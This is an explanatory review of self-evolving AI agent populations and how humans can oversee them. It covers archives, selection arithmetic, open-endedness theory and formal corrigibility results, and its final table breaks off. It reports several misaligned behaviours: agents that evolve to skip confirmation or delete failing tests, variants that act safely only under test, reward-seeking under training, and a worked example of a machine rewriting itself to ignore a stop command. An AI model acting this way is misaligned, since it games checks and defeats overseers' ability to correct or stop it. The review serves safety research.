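# Open-ended populations of self-modifying AI agents and human oversight of how they evolve

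## What self-modifying agent populations are and where a human can step in

A self-modifying agent population is a collection of AI agents that produce new versions of themselves by changing their own code, prompts, memory, tools or model weights. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that completes tasks by taking actions such as editing files or running code. The system stores the new versions, tests them and builds further versions from them, which creates lineages, or chains of versions linked by descent. Researchers build such systems because this process can produce designs that no engineer asked for. That also makes the systems difficult to oversee, since nobody can list in advance what the process may produce.

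### The evolutionary step

The system picks a parent from its archive of past versions. The parent examines records of its own failures, proposes a change and applies it to a copy of itself. An evaluator (whatever test or judge supplies the score) runs the new version on a set of tasks. The system then adds the new version to the archive or discards it, and picks the next parent. Each cycle is an evolutionary step.

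*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) admits to its archive any coding agent that runs and can still edit code, however badly it scores. An invented archive of four coding agents shows why the system admits low scorers.

| Agent | Parent | What changed | Tasks solved (of 50) | Children so far | Chance of becoming the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | starting version | 10 | 2 | 9% |
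| B | A | gained a tool for searching files | 15 | 1 | 21% |
| C | A | edits single lines instead of rewriting whole files | 8 | 0 | 22% |
| D | B | makes three attempts and submits the best | 17 | 0 | 47% |

The last column is each agent's score divided by one more than its number of children, scaled so that the column adds up to 100% before rounding. This simplifies Zhang and colleagues' rule, which favours strong agents with few children and always leaves every agent some chance of being chosen. C is the worst agent in the archive, but it is more likely than B to be chosen as a parent because it has no children yet.

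Suppose C is selected as the next parent. Its logs show that most of its failures come from edits landing on the wrong line, so it adds line numbers to its file viewer, and the child, E, solves 21 tasks. Neither change helps much alone, because editing by line without line numbers lowers the score, and line numbers do little for an agent that rewrites whole files. A system that kept only its best version would have discarded C and then needed to find both changes at once by chance. Researchers call a version like C a stepping stone, and the best agent in one of Zhang and colleagues' runs had two ancestors that scored below their own parents. C is also worth keeping because it solved only two fewer tasks than A out of 50, and that gap may just be bad luck.

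Keeping weak versions uses up testing budget, and most of them probably never lead to better ones. The archive also keeps versions with harmful behavior as readily as those with a promising but incomplete idea, and either kind can become a parent many steps later. A person who inspects only the top scorer, D, will miss the next parent 53% of the time.

### What a new version inherits

Children can inherit changes to any of these parts:

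- code, such as the routine that decides when to retry a failed command
- prompts, the standing instructions that the language model receives
- memory, such as notes from earlier tasks
- tools, such as a file editor or a web search
- workflow, the order of the steps and the division of work between agents
- weights, the numbers inside the language model itself, which change only through training

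*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls everything in an agent except the model's weights the "scaffold". Changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo, while changes to the weights take longer but are more durable. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves only the scaffold.

How dangerous a change is depends partly on which part of the agent carries it. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that the same content can be harmless as passing context, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical as a workflow rule. For example, the note "the tests in this project are broken, skip them" may be correct for one project on one afternoon, but as an inherited rule it produces a lineage of agents that skip tests. Chen and colleagues conclude that a higher score shows an update is useful but does not authorize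 its wider reuse.

A single agent can do all this without a population by repeatedly rewriting itself, with each version replacing the last. A bad edit then carries over to every later version. Zhang and colleagues tested this setup for comparison and found that one poor self-modification made further improvement harder.

A population adds selection, the process by which some versions leave more descendants than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose half the agents in a population ask for confirmation before they delete files, and the pause takes time, so they solve 15 tasks while the others solve 17. If each generation draws its parents in proportion to score, and children inherit their parents' habit, the ratio of agents that don't ask to agents that do grows by a factor of 17/15 per generation. After ten generations, the agents that don't ask outnumber the others by about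 3.5 to one. This happens even though no agent has the goal of escaping oversight, and a reviewer who read every change might find none of them alarming.

### Open-ended search and fixed objectives

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. The noise on an untuned television is not open-ended because, although it never repeats, an observer can't learn anything from it. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt this definition, which also has a mathematical form. They treat open-endedness as a matter of degree, ranging from static models to agents that adapt indefinitely.

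The usual alternative is to optimise a fixed objective, as in a program that plans delivery van routes to burn the least fuel. Its progress has a direction and, at least in principle, an end. People can also predict that whatever the program does next will probably save fuel. Sheth and colleagues argue that they can't make such a prediction about an open-ended system. Guidance that suited the early versions may also stop working, because both the agents and their surroundings have changed. Sheth and colleagues describe the result as a trade of control for creativity.

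Their argument applies fully to few existing systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine explores many lineages at once, but it scores all of them on a fixed coding benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues write that a truly open-ended process would let the tasks evolve as well. So an observer can predict roughly where such a system is heading (towards higher scores) but has much less idea how it will get there, which may matter more for safety than the score. A fixed benchmark also creates a risk of objective hacking, in which agents raise the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

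### Where a human can act

A human can first step in when writing the evaluator. This form of control takes little effort because the evaluator shapes every later step, but for the same reason a mistake in it reaches every lineage. In the example of the agents that ask before deleting, the designer could have reversed the trend by giving credit for asking. The designer can also decide what the agents may not change. Zhang and colleagues kept the rule for choosing parents and the upkeep of the archive outside the code their agents could edit.

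Once the loop is running, a human can approve each change before the new version enters the archive. At least in research, the changes can be few enough for one reviewer to read them all. The Darwin Gödel Machine generated 80 agents in about two weeks, or about six a day. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system they built at the company Weco AI. It proposed 99 rewrites of an AI research agent in eight days, or about twelve a day. It is much less clear whether a reviewer can tell from the text of a change what it will do three generations later.

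A human who approves parents acts more like an animal breeder, letting new versions into the archive and deciding which of them can be used to produce further versions. This suits faults that show up only after a while. C, for example, could stay in the archive for study while the system stops building on it. Approving release means deciding which versions may leave the sandbox, the isolated environment where they run, and do real work. This protects users but doesn't affect the population, because a version that the human refused to release can still be used as a parent.

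Finally, a human can stop the loop or roll it back to an earlier state. Rollback depends on records, so Zhang and colleagues log every change and its ancestry. If B turns out to have a fault, removing B is not enough even with good records, because D probably has the fault too, and so may any agent that has copied B's notes or tools. In a survey of 683 papers, Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair descendants, or on whether a fault returns once the agents resume adapting.

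Researchers have proposed three remedies that build on these opportunities:

- Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept, and not obstruct, correction, change or shutdown by its overseers, and the proposal is to build agents that have this disposition and pass it on to the versions they create.
- An approval gate is a point at which a proposed change waits until a human or an automatic check accepts it, and the proposal is to place gates at critical steps, whose effects are large or hard to reverse, such as a change to the evaluator, to permissions or to what is released.
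- A co-evolving constraint is a safety rule, test or overseer that its keepers, or the system itself, update as the agents change, so that it still fits agents its first authors did not foresee.

### From artificial life to the systems of 2026

The idea is much older than language models. In the late 1940s, John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce by following and copying a description of itself, which could vary from copy to copy. Artificial life researchers later tried to recreate evolution's endless novelty inside a computer, for instance in Tierra, a world of self-copying programs from the early 1990s. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a symbolic AI program, was rewriting its own problem-solving rules by the early 1980s, although Ren and colleagues stress that it relied on its user to interpret the results and prune unproductive rules, so a human was in effect the evaluator. Jürgen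 Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 was a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable version became possible only with capable language-model agents; an early step was Evolution through Large Models, which used a language model to propose mutations. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaced proof with testing in 2025. Hyperagents, a successor, also made the component that proposes changes editable. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) places Hyperagents at the end of a progression that began with fixed improvement loops.

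Bounded loops of this kind work. AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 proposed rewrites, and its best agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The seven acceptances alone are weak evidence. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate that a loop judging 99 worthless proposals by noisy scores would accept 4.2 of them on average, under simple assumptions about the noise, and two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four. The final agent's results on four benchmarks not used in selection are persuasive, because it matched or beat the engineers' agent on all of them.

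For improvement to accelerate itself, the process that improves the agents would also have to get better. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the agent from the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates and applies changes, and note that the agent can improve without the improver getting better. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an evolved agent was a better improver by letting it do the rewriting. It produced further accepted improvements, but the results were too noisy to clearly distinguish its performance from that of the engineers' agent, and more runs would have cost too much.

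Few studies directly test whether a later improver is better than an earlier one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, only four had run an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point on the same budget. The later improver did better in three of those four, and the fourth gave mixed results. In MetaRSI, one of those three, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. This is evidence of a better improver over a limited range. To show acceleration, researchers would have to repeat the test over many rounds and find the advantage growing. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reviewed the published work in September and concluded that it does not yet establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

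The newest evidence supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2 December 2026) reports how 13 leading models did on 45 AI research tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Yi and Gosai concluded that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. Their benchmark measures skills that they think a self-improvement loop would need, but it does not run such a loop. Those skills are improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

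Three days earlier Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because companies define the term differently. Some count any contribution by AI to the next model as recursive self-improvement, and others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Recursive self-improvement in the looser sense is well under way. Anthropic's model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision. At Google DeepMind, AI writes more than 75% of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated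 guidance or contributions from a person.

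## Theoretical arguments that open-ended evolution resists prediction

Human controls on a self-modifying population would matter much less if somebody could predict what the population was going to produce. The arguments that nobody can are mostly theoretical, and several have titles that promise more than the reasoning delivers. What survives is still awkward for anyone who hopes to certify such a system once and then leave it running. (One well-known result, that no procedure can work out from the code how every possible program will behave, applies to ordinary software as well, so it does little to single out evolving agents.)

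### The designer's indirect influence

A designer's intentions reach an evolved agent indirectly, and *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes three levels at which they can get lost. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including the avoidance of harm, even if nobody writes that down. The explicit incentives are what the search algorithm rewards. The agent incentives are the goals that the resulting agents act on, if those agents can learn for themselves.

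In a population of coding agents, for example, the designer wants software that works and does no damage, but the algorithm rewards agents for passing tests. An agent that evolved under this reward might follow a rule like "make the test report show no failures", which usually leads it to fix the bug but occasionally to delete the test.

Ecoffet and colleagues classify a mismatch between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives as a specification problem, a category that includes objective hacking. A mismatch between the explicit incentives and the agent's incentives is harder to notice because it may make no difference until the environment changes. They give the example of hunger, which helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but in rich countries today, more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

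In most machine learning, designers directly reward the result they want, such as accuracy in an image classifier. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is often only a guess about which conditions will produce creative results. A designer who hopes to create general intelligence by imitating biology would reward survival and reproduction, although neither has any obvious connection with intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules under which other people invent products but doesn't choose the products.

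The comparison fits some systems better than others. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewards agents for solving coding tasks, which is close to the skill its designers want, so they influence that skill fairly directly. They have much less influence over anything the benchmark omits, including most of what people mean by safety. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim that the outcome must be unpredictable. Small changes in a complex system's starting conditions can have large effects later, but the system may also settle into broad patterns that a designer could learn to exploit. The evidence from natural and laboratory replays of evolution is mixed.

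Ecoffet and colleagues also point out that a designer might want agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them, as humans did, which complicates their own worry. Evolution rewarded reproduction, but people now use birth control, make art and argue about justice. A society devoted entirely to maximizing reproduction would drop most of this as waste. They conclude that nearly everything of moral worth came from humanity's escape from evolution's incentives. Safety researchers usually try instead to tie an agent firmly to a well-chosen objective, because a powerful agent that pursues a slightly wrong one could do enormous damage.

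This is a good argument against treating every departure from the explicit incentives as a fault, but it is a poor reason to rely on such departures, because the people who judge humanity's escape a success are the ones who escaped. A designer who had wanted as many descendants as possible would have called birth control a disaster. Agents that stopped pursuing a benchmark might likewise develop in ways that people would welcome or hate. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the odds may depend partly on whether objective moral truths exist for a rational agent to discover, a question philosophers are unlikely to settle before companies deploy such systems.

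### Why a safety certificate needs an expiry date

Sheth and colleagues adopt the definition of open-endedness from Hughes and colleagues (2024), which consists of two inequalities. Let L(t, s) be the expected error of an observer who watches the system up to step t, stops learning, and then predicts what the system will produce at a later step s.

- Novelty: for any steps t < s, there is a step u after s such that L(t, u) > L(t, s).
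- Learnability: for any steps t < s < u, L(s, u) < L(t, u).

Novelty means that an observer who stops learning will eventually see something harder to predict than anything before it. Learnability means that watching for longer always improves an observer's predictions of the remaining output.

Sheth and colleagues infer that safety approval can't be permanent. In their model, an observer at a given step estimates how much harm a future artifact will do, and certifies it if the estimate is at or below a threshold. One artifact can pass while a later one fails, so a certificate for today's agents doesn't cover their descendants.

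Part of this follows from the definition, because a fixed observer's predictions become outdated, and so does any certificate that rests on them. But neither inequality includes harm. A program that kept inventing knitting patterns could satisfy both forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that alignment failures don't follow from novelty and learnability alone. Their formal condition for an expired certificate also uses the same observer's estimates, made at the same moment, for both artifacts, so it describes a danger that the observer already foresees. A harmful artifact that the observer expects to be harmless is more worrying.

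The novelty condition also concerns an observer who has stopped learning, whereas a sensible overseer would keep learning. The learnability condition is more encouraging, but it only shows that one observer predicts better than another, not that either predicts well. One example is an overseer who updates after every step and needs to predict only the next one. All three invented error functions below satisfy both inequalities.

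| Expected error L(t, s) | Error on the next step after watching 10 steps | After watching 100 steps | The overseer's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| s − t | 1 | 1 | stays equally hard |
| s − t/2 | 6 | 51 | keeps getting harder |
| 1 − t/s | 0.09 | 0.01 | almost disappears |

So a system can be open-ended by this definition and still become easier to oversee if the overseer keeps learning, but it can also leave the overseer further behind with every step. The error also depends on how often the overseer reviews the population. If the error is s − t, reviewing every ten steps keeps it from exceeding 10, while reviewing every hundred steps lets it reach 100.

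To find out which pattern a real population follows, researchers would want to run it many times and compare the results. Sheth and colleagues point out that this is difficult because small early differences can send two runs in different directions. Also, when experimenters change one condition, they can't easily separate its direct effect from the further changes it sets off.

Some forms of control, such as blocking network access or stopping the loop, don't depend on prediction. A population without network access can't send emails, whatever it evolves into, as long as the barrier holds. The definition gives no reason to think such measures must fail, but it is a reason to distrust a safety case that consists mainly of tests on early versions.

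### The trade-off between speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also propose a trilemma. They argue that an open-ended system can't maximize speed, novelty and safety at once, and that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Speed is the rate at which the system produces artifacts, and safety includes keeping to constraints and avoiding harm. They call the trade-off structural but don't derive it from the inequalities.

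A shortage of reviewers could by itself force operators to choose between restricting a population's evolution and leaving some changes unreviewed. For example, if one reviewer works 40 hours a week and needs ten minutes to check a change that resembles earlier ones and two hours to check an unfamiliar one, they can check 240 familiar changes or 20 unfamiliar ones a week. If the population produces 100 unfamiliar changes a week, its operators can slow it down, confine it to familiar changes, or let 80 through unreviewed.

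On this account the trade-off is real but not fixed, so "necessarily" is too strong. Five reviewers could read all 100 changes, and better tools might let one reviewer do it. Many systems could also be made safer without becoming slower or less creative. For instance, an engineer can correct a careless permission setting, which makes a system less safe without making it faster or more creative.

Sheth and colleagues offer as evidence the growth of OpenClaw, a system for running personal AI agents. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, and its public registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. This fits the trilemma, but it also fits the usual neglect of security in fast-growing products. Their practical advice is sounder than their claim that the trilemma is unavoidable. They recommend that developers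 decide openly how much safety to give up for speed or novelty, and that they accept less risk in drug discovery than in a video game.

### Populations that learn only from themselves

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a more ambitious trilemma, with a proof. It argues that no society of agents can combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from human input and unchanging safety.

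The model treats an agent as a probability distribution over everything it might write. An agent is safer the closer its distribution is to an ideal one, π*, which gives nearly all its weight to outputs people would find acceptable. In each round, the agents generate a sample of N outputs, possibly filtered by some internal rule, and retrain on it. Isolation means that the population's next state depends only on its current state and on chance, so no new information about π* comes in.

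The proof starts from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. By this theorem, if each state in a chain depends only on the one before, information about the original source can't increase along the chain, just as a photocopy of a photocopy can't recover a detail the first copy lost.

Wang and colleagues then explain how retraining can lose rare safe behaviors. If a safe behavior makes up a share p of the agents' output, a sample of N outputs will miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. For example, if the right response to a rare kind of emergency appears once in 10,000 outputs, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. Retraining on that sample does nothing to preserve the behavior, and Wang and colleagues assume that it then becomes rarer on average. That makes the next sample more likely to miss it too.

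As such behaviors disappear, the population moves away from π*. Wang and colleagues measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the agents give little probability to outputs that are common under π*. The divergence can grow because the agents produce more unsafe output or because they concentrate on a narrow range of safe outputs.

That second possibility weakens the link between the theorem and what most people mean by safety. An agent that answered every request with the same refusal would be far from π* but hardly dangerous. The information argument is also weaker than it first looks, because a quantity that can't increase doesn't have to decrease. A population that copied its safety rules exactly from one round to the next would lose nothing. The decline begins only once some safe behaviors have become rare enough for samples to miss. Wang and colleagues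 write in their corollary that isolated evolution "typically" degrades safety, but in their subtitle they describe safety as "always vanishing". They also invoke the second law of thermodynamics as an analogy, but the proof doesn't use it.

Wang and colleagues' observations come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents there invented a religion called Crustafarianism and recruited one another to it. Others joined a thread about destroying human civilization and added details to the plan. One proposed replacing English with a compressed language of 256 logical symbols. Wang and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations, and some may be little more than role-play. The agents also have human owners who can instruct them, so Moltbook isn't isolated in the way the proof requires.

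Wang and colleagues' experiments come closer to the theory. They built two closed systems from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and ran each for 20 rounds. In one system, agents that set questions and agents that answered them trained each other by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. The average harmfulness of this system's answers to adversarial prompts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The other system accumulated shared memories instead. Its resistance to adversarial prompts fell more slowly, but its accuracy on questions that invite common falsehoods fell faster. These declines are consistent with the theory, but neither system was compared with a matching one that received human correction, so the experiments can't show that isolation caused them.

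The trilemma is most useful as a design constraint. For safety to last, information about what people accept must keep entering the loop. A human reviewer at an approval gate supplies some of this information with every verdict, which breaks the isolation that the theorem assumes. A benchmark written by people also supplies information, but only about what it tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore receives fresh information about coding at every step but very little about safety. The theorem doesn't establish how much information would be enough.

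Chen and colleagues are more cautious about how safety declines. They suggest that drift may occur when locally successful updates are reused more widely, but they explicitly do not claim that usefulness and safety are always opposed.

### The arithmetic of selection

In the earlier example, agents that didn't ask before deleting files spread because they scored higher. We can use the same kind of arithmetic to calculate how fast a population's average rate of unsafe action can rise. Suppose 90% of the agents act unsafely in 1% of their tasks, and the other 10% do so in 5% of theirs. Each less safe agent leaves 1.5 times as many offspring as a safer one, and every child behaves exactly like its parent.

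The average rate of unsafe action rises from 1.4% to about 2.8% after five generations and to 4.5% after ten, when the less safe type makes up 86% of the population.

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates the ways in which an average like this can change:

Change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is an agent's rate of unsafe action, w is its number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in z between an agent's offspring and the agent itself. The Cov(w, z) term measures selection and is positive when agents that act unsafely more often also have more offspring. The Δz term measures changes in z during transmission from parents to offspring.

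In the first generation of the example, the covariance is 0.18 and the average number of offspring is 1.05, relative to 1 for the safer type. Dividing the covariance by the average number of offspring gives 0.17, so average z rises from 1.4% to 1.57%. Δz is zero because every child is a perfect copy. If the less safe type had no reproductive advantage, the covariance would also be zero, and average z would stay at 1.4% apart from random fluctuation.

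Biological mutations are mostly random, so their effects on a trait often partly cancel. An agent that rewrites itself changes its offspring deliberately, and it may make the same kind of change repeatedly. Transmission could therefore matter more in these populations than it usually does in nature, for better or worse. If every child were 0.17 percentage points safer than its parent, the average would hold steady in that first generation despite selection. Corrigibility that agents reliably pass on would work through transmission, while an approval gate works mainly through selection, by changing how many offspring each type keeps.

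A gate that never rejects the safer type by mistake must remove at least a third of the less safe type's offspring to stop that type from spreading, because two thirds of 1.5 is 1. A real gate would have to tell the types apart by testing them. If it gave each new version ten tasks and rejected any version that acted unsafely even once, it would pass about 60% of the less safe offspring and 90% of the safer ones, which is just enough to cancel the less safe type's advantage. If both types acted unsafely fifty times less often, the gate would need about 500 tasks per version to have the same effect. Either test works only if agents behave the same way under test as they do in use.

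The Price equation describes change in any population, but it predicts nothing until someone supplies the number of offspring that each type will leave. This makes selection easy to calculate afterwards but hard to forecast. The figure of 4.5% depends on the advantage staying at 1.5 for ten generations. In an open-ended population, the tasks, the competing agents and perhaps the evaluator all change, so the advantage could grow, vanish or reverse.

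### Natural selection and who controls reproduction

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applied this kind of reasoning to the whole AI industry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems meet the minimum conditions for natural selection because they vary, new ones inherit features from old ones, and competition removes the unsuccessful ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expects it to give AI systems drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources.

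Hendrycks's argument differs from a better-known one, instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich explicitly set aside in *The Selfish Machine*. Instrumental convergence holds that a capable system would seek to survive and gain resources because these help with almost any goal, even if selection had never acted on it. Hendrycks's argument depends on selection favoring selfishness, not on how an AI reasons.

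In a comment on *AI and Evolution* (2023), a forum post presenting Hendrycks's paper, a reader named EJT points out that behavior can be selfish in the evolutionary sense without having a selfish motive. A parent's care for a child is selfish in the evolutionary sense because it doesn't reduce the parent's reproductive success, but the parent may care about the child for the child's own sake. By the same logic, if people copy the AI systems that treat them well, selection could favor systems that really do care about people, but it could equally favor systems that are good at appearing to care.

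Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the market weeds out unsuccessful AI systems, but they disagree with him about what follows. In a shorter presentation of *The Selfish Machine*, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian spaces, which arrange cases of evolution along several scales, including how faithfully offspring copy their parents and how smoothly an organism's success changes with small alterations. The more that intelligent planners direct the process, the less it resembles natural selection in the wild. They call the planned version domestication and note that people could select AI systems for docility and obedience. They accept that systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

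In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI*. They similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. In an ecosystem, they write, selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple systems.

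Maarten Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that evolution by itself doesn't make AI dangerous. Boudry thinks the danger depends on which pressures select the systems and who controls their reproduction, and that AI is for now further from the ecosystem scenario than Müller and colleagues suggest.

They regard even the breeder scenario as unstable. Farmers have bred animals for traits that don't help the animals escape, such as milk yield, but developers breed AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help them escape. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The researchers therefore call for absolute central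 human control.

Whether control has to be perfect depends on which variants arise. In the example with two types of agent, a gate that removes only half of the less safe type's offspring still makes that type die out, because it then multiplies by 0.75 each generation instead of 1.5. But if the gate's designers missed a variant that is just as unsafe in use yet behaves safely under test, the gate removes none of its offspring, and it still multiplies by 1.5. If it starts at one agent for every thousand of the safer type, it catches up in about 17 generations. This supports Müller and colleagues' argument if such variants arise and pass the trait on. It doesn't show that selection always favors evasion most, and overseers can also change the tests.

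In a later exchange, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that overseers will have to judge complex AI systems by their behavior, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophes. A system that fails disastrously once in a million tasks has a 99.9% chance of passing a thousand tests in a row. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but they worry that self-copying systems could move from an environment controlled by a breeder into an ecosystem. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which gives a reason to act under uncertainty but is not evidence of how near the danger is.

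The objection that humans still control AI reproduction is a good reply to the ecosystem scenario, at least for most systems today, but a much weaker reply to the arithmetic of selection. In the two-type example, the less safe type would have spread even if people had controlled every step of reproduction, because nobody had made safety part of the selection criterion. Experiments in which breeders selected foxes for tameness suggest that docility responds to selection, but the breeders had to select for it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to breeding, since people wrote the rule for choosing parents, but a program applies the rule and no person checks how each parent behaves.

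Real deployments may also fall between the two scenarios. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but argue that regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" to help regulators decide when a deployment is evolvable enough to justify controls on its replication.

### Selection inside a single model

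Selection can also occur within a single model. In reinforcement learning, habits and lines of reasoning compete much as agents do in an archive. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues published on 3 December 2026, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several models and training setups.

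One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training should favor strategies that work in many environments, including the pursuit of reward for its own sake. If 10,000 training episodes are split equally among 100 environments, a habit that helps in only one environment has 100 chances to earn reward, while a habit of working out and doing whatever the grader rewards has up to 10,000. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, similarly showed that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start. Open-ended systems that invent new tasks for their agents provide this kind of variety.

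The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that, over one reinforcement learning run, later versions of a model were more likely than earlier ones to favor what their grader would reward when it conflicted with what users or developers wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce this effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One failed replication, done on a different model for a training course, is not strong evidence against the theory. But it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the details of a training run, so developers would have to measure the pressures in each run before they could predict which traits will spread.

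## Formal results on agents that accept correction and pass it on to successors

If nobody can forecast which traits a population will evolve, its designers might try to ensure from the start that every agent accepts correction and builds only agents that accept it too. Theorists were working on this long before such populations existed. They usually study an idealized agent that calculates which action best serves its goal. This idealization describes language models poorly, but it makes proofs possible. Theorists have proved that some agents would accept correction, under fairly strong assumptions. They more often assume than prove that the agents' descendants would accept it too.

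### Proof protects the stated goal

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with axioms about its hardware, its environment, its own code and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The program's proof searcher generates candidate rewrites of the code, together with proofs about them. The machine makes a rewrite when the searcher finds a proof that doing so now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. A rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

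Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is worth more than leaving the code alone, because an unchanged machine would keep searching and might find something better. It therefore won't make a small improvement that provably rules out a larger one. It also misses any improvement it can't prove, and Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either.

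None of this protects human control. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over its remaining life, and it explicitly allows for actions that extend that life. Suppose a machine earns one unit of reward an hour on a 100-hour job, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will stop it halfway. If it leaves its code alone, it can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 units. If it spends an hour rewriting itself to ignore the stop command, it can expect 99. A machine whose axioms include these facts could prove that the rewrite is an improvement, and so would make it.

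A designer could add obedience to the utility function, but would have to define it correctly the first time, because the machine would preserve a mistaken definition just as it would a correct one. Later systems judge rewrites by benchmark scores instead of proofs, as Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, but benchmarks protect human control no better than proofs do unless someone makes human control part of the score.

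### Trusting an equally strong successor

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described another difficulty with relying on proof, which arises when an agent builds another agent as capable as itself. Suppose a parent takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe, and wants to build a child that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The parent can't foresee everything the child will do, so it needs a general guarantee that whenever the child proves from T that an action is safe, the action really is safe.

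A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. For any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S. A parent with the general guarantee could apply it to 0 = 1, and T would then prove 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, it can't prove the guarantee for every statement. The LessWrong entry on *tiling agents*, which build similar or better versions of themselves in a repeating pattern, calls this the Löbian obstacle.

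A parent agent can still trust a child with weaker axioms. If the founder of a lineage has ten layers of axioms, each justifying trust in the layers beneath it, it can give nine to its child and eight to its grandchild, but after ten generations none are left. This doesn't suit a lineage that is supposed to get stronger. A more practical solution is to keep the checker outside the lineage and give it stronger axioms than any of the agents have. The checker can then approve each generation without trusting a copy of itself, but the lineage can never improve the checker.

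The obstacle prevents an agent from being certain that its successor reasons well, but the agent could still have excellent evidence of it, much as people trust arithmetic without a proof that it is consistent. Even a complete solution would only ensure that the successor keeps the parent's goal, which may do little for the operators, as the example of the 100-hour job shows.

### When a rational agent would change its own goal

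In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed that whether an agent able to rewrite its goal would choose an easier one depends on how it evaluates the future. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can change its utility function so that every outcome gets the highest possible score.

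Suppose the agent now wins 70% of its games but would win none after the change, because it would no longer care which moves it made. The table shows how three types of agent would evaluate the change.

| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value without the change | Value with the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
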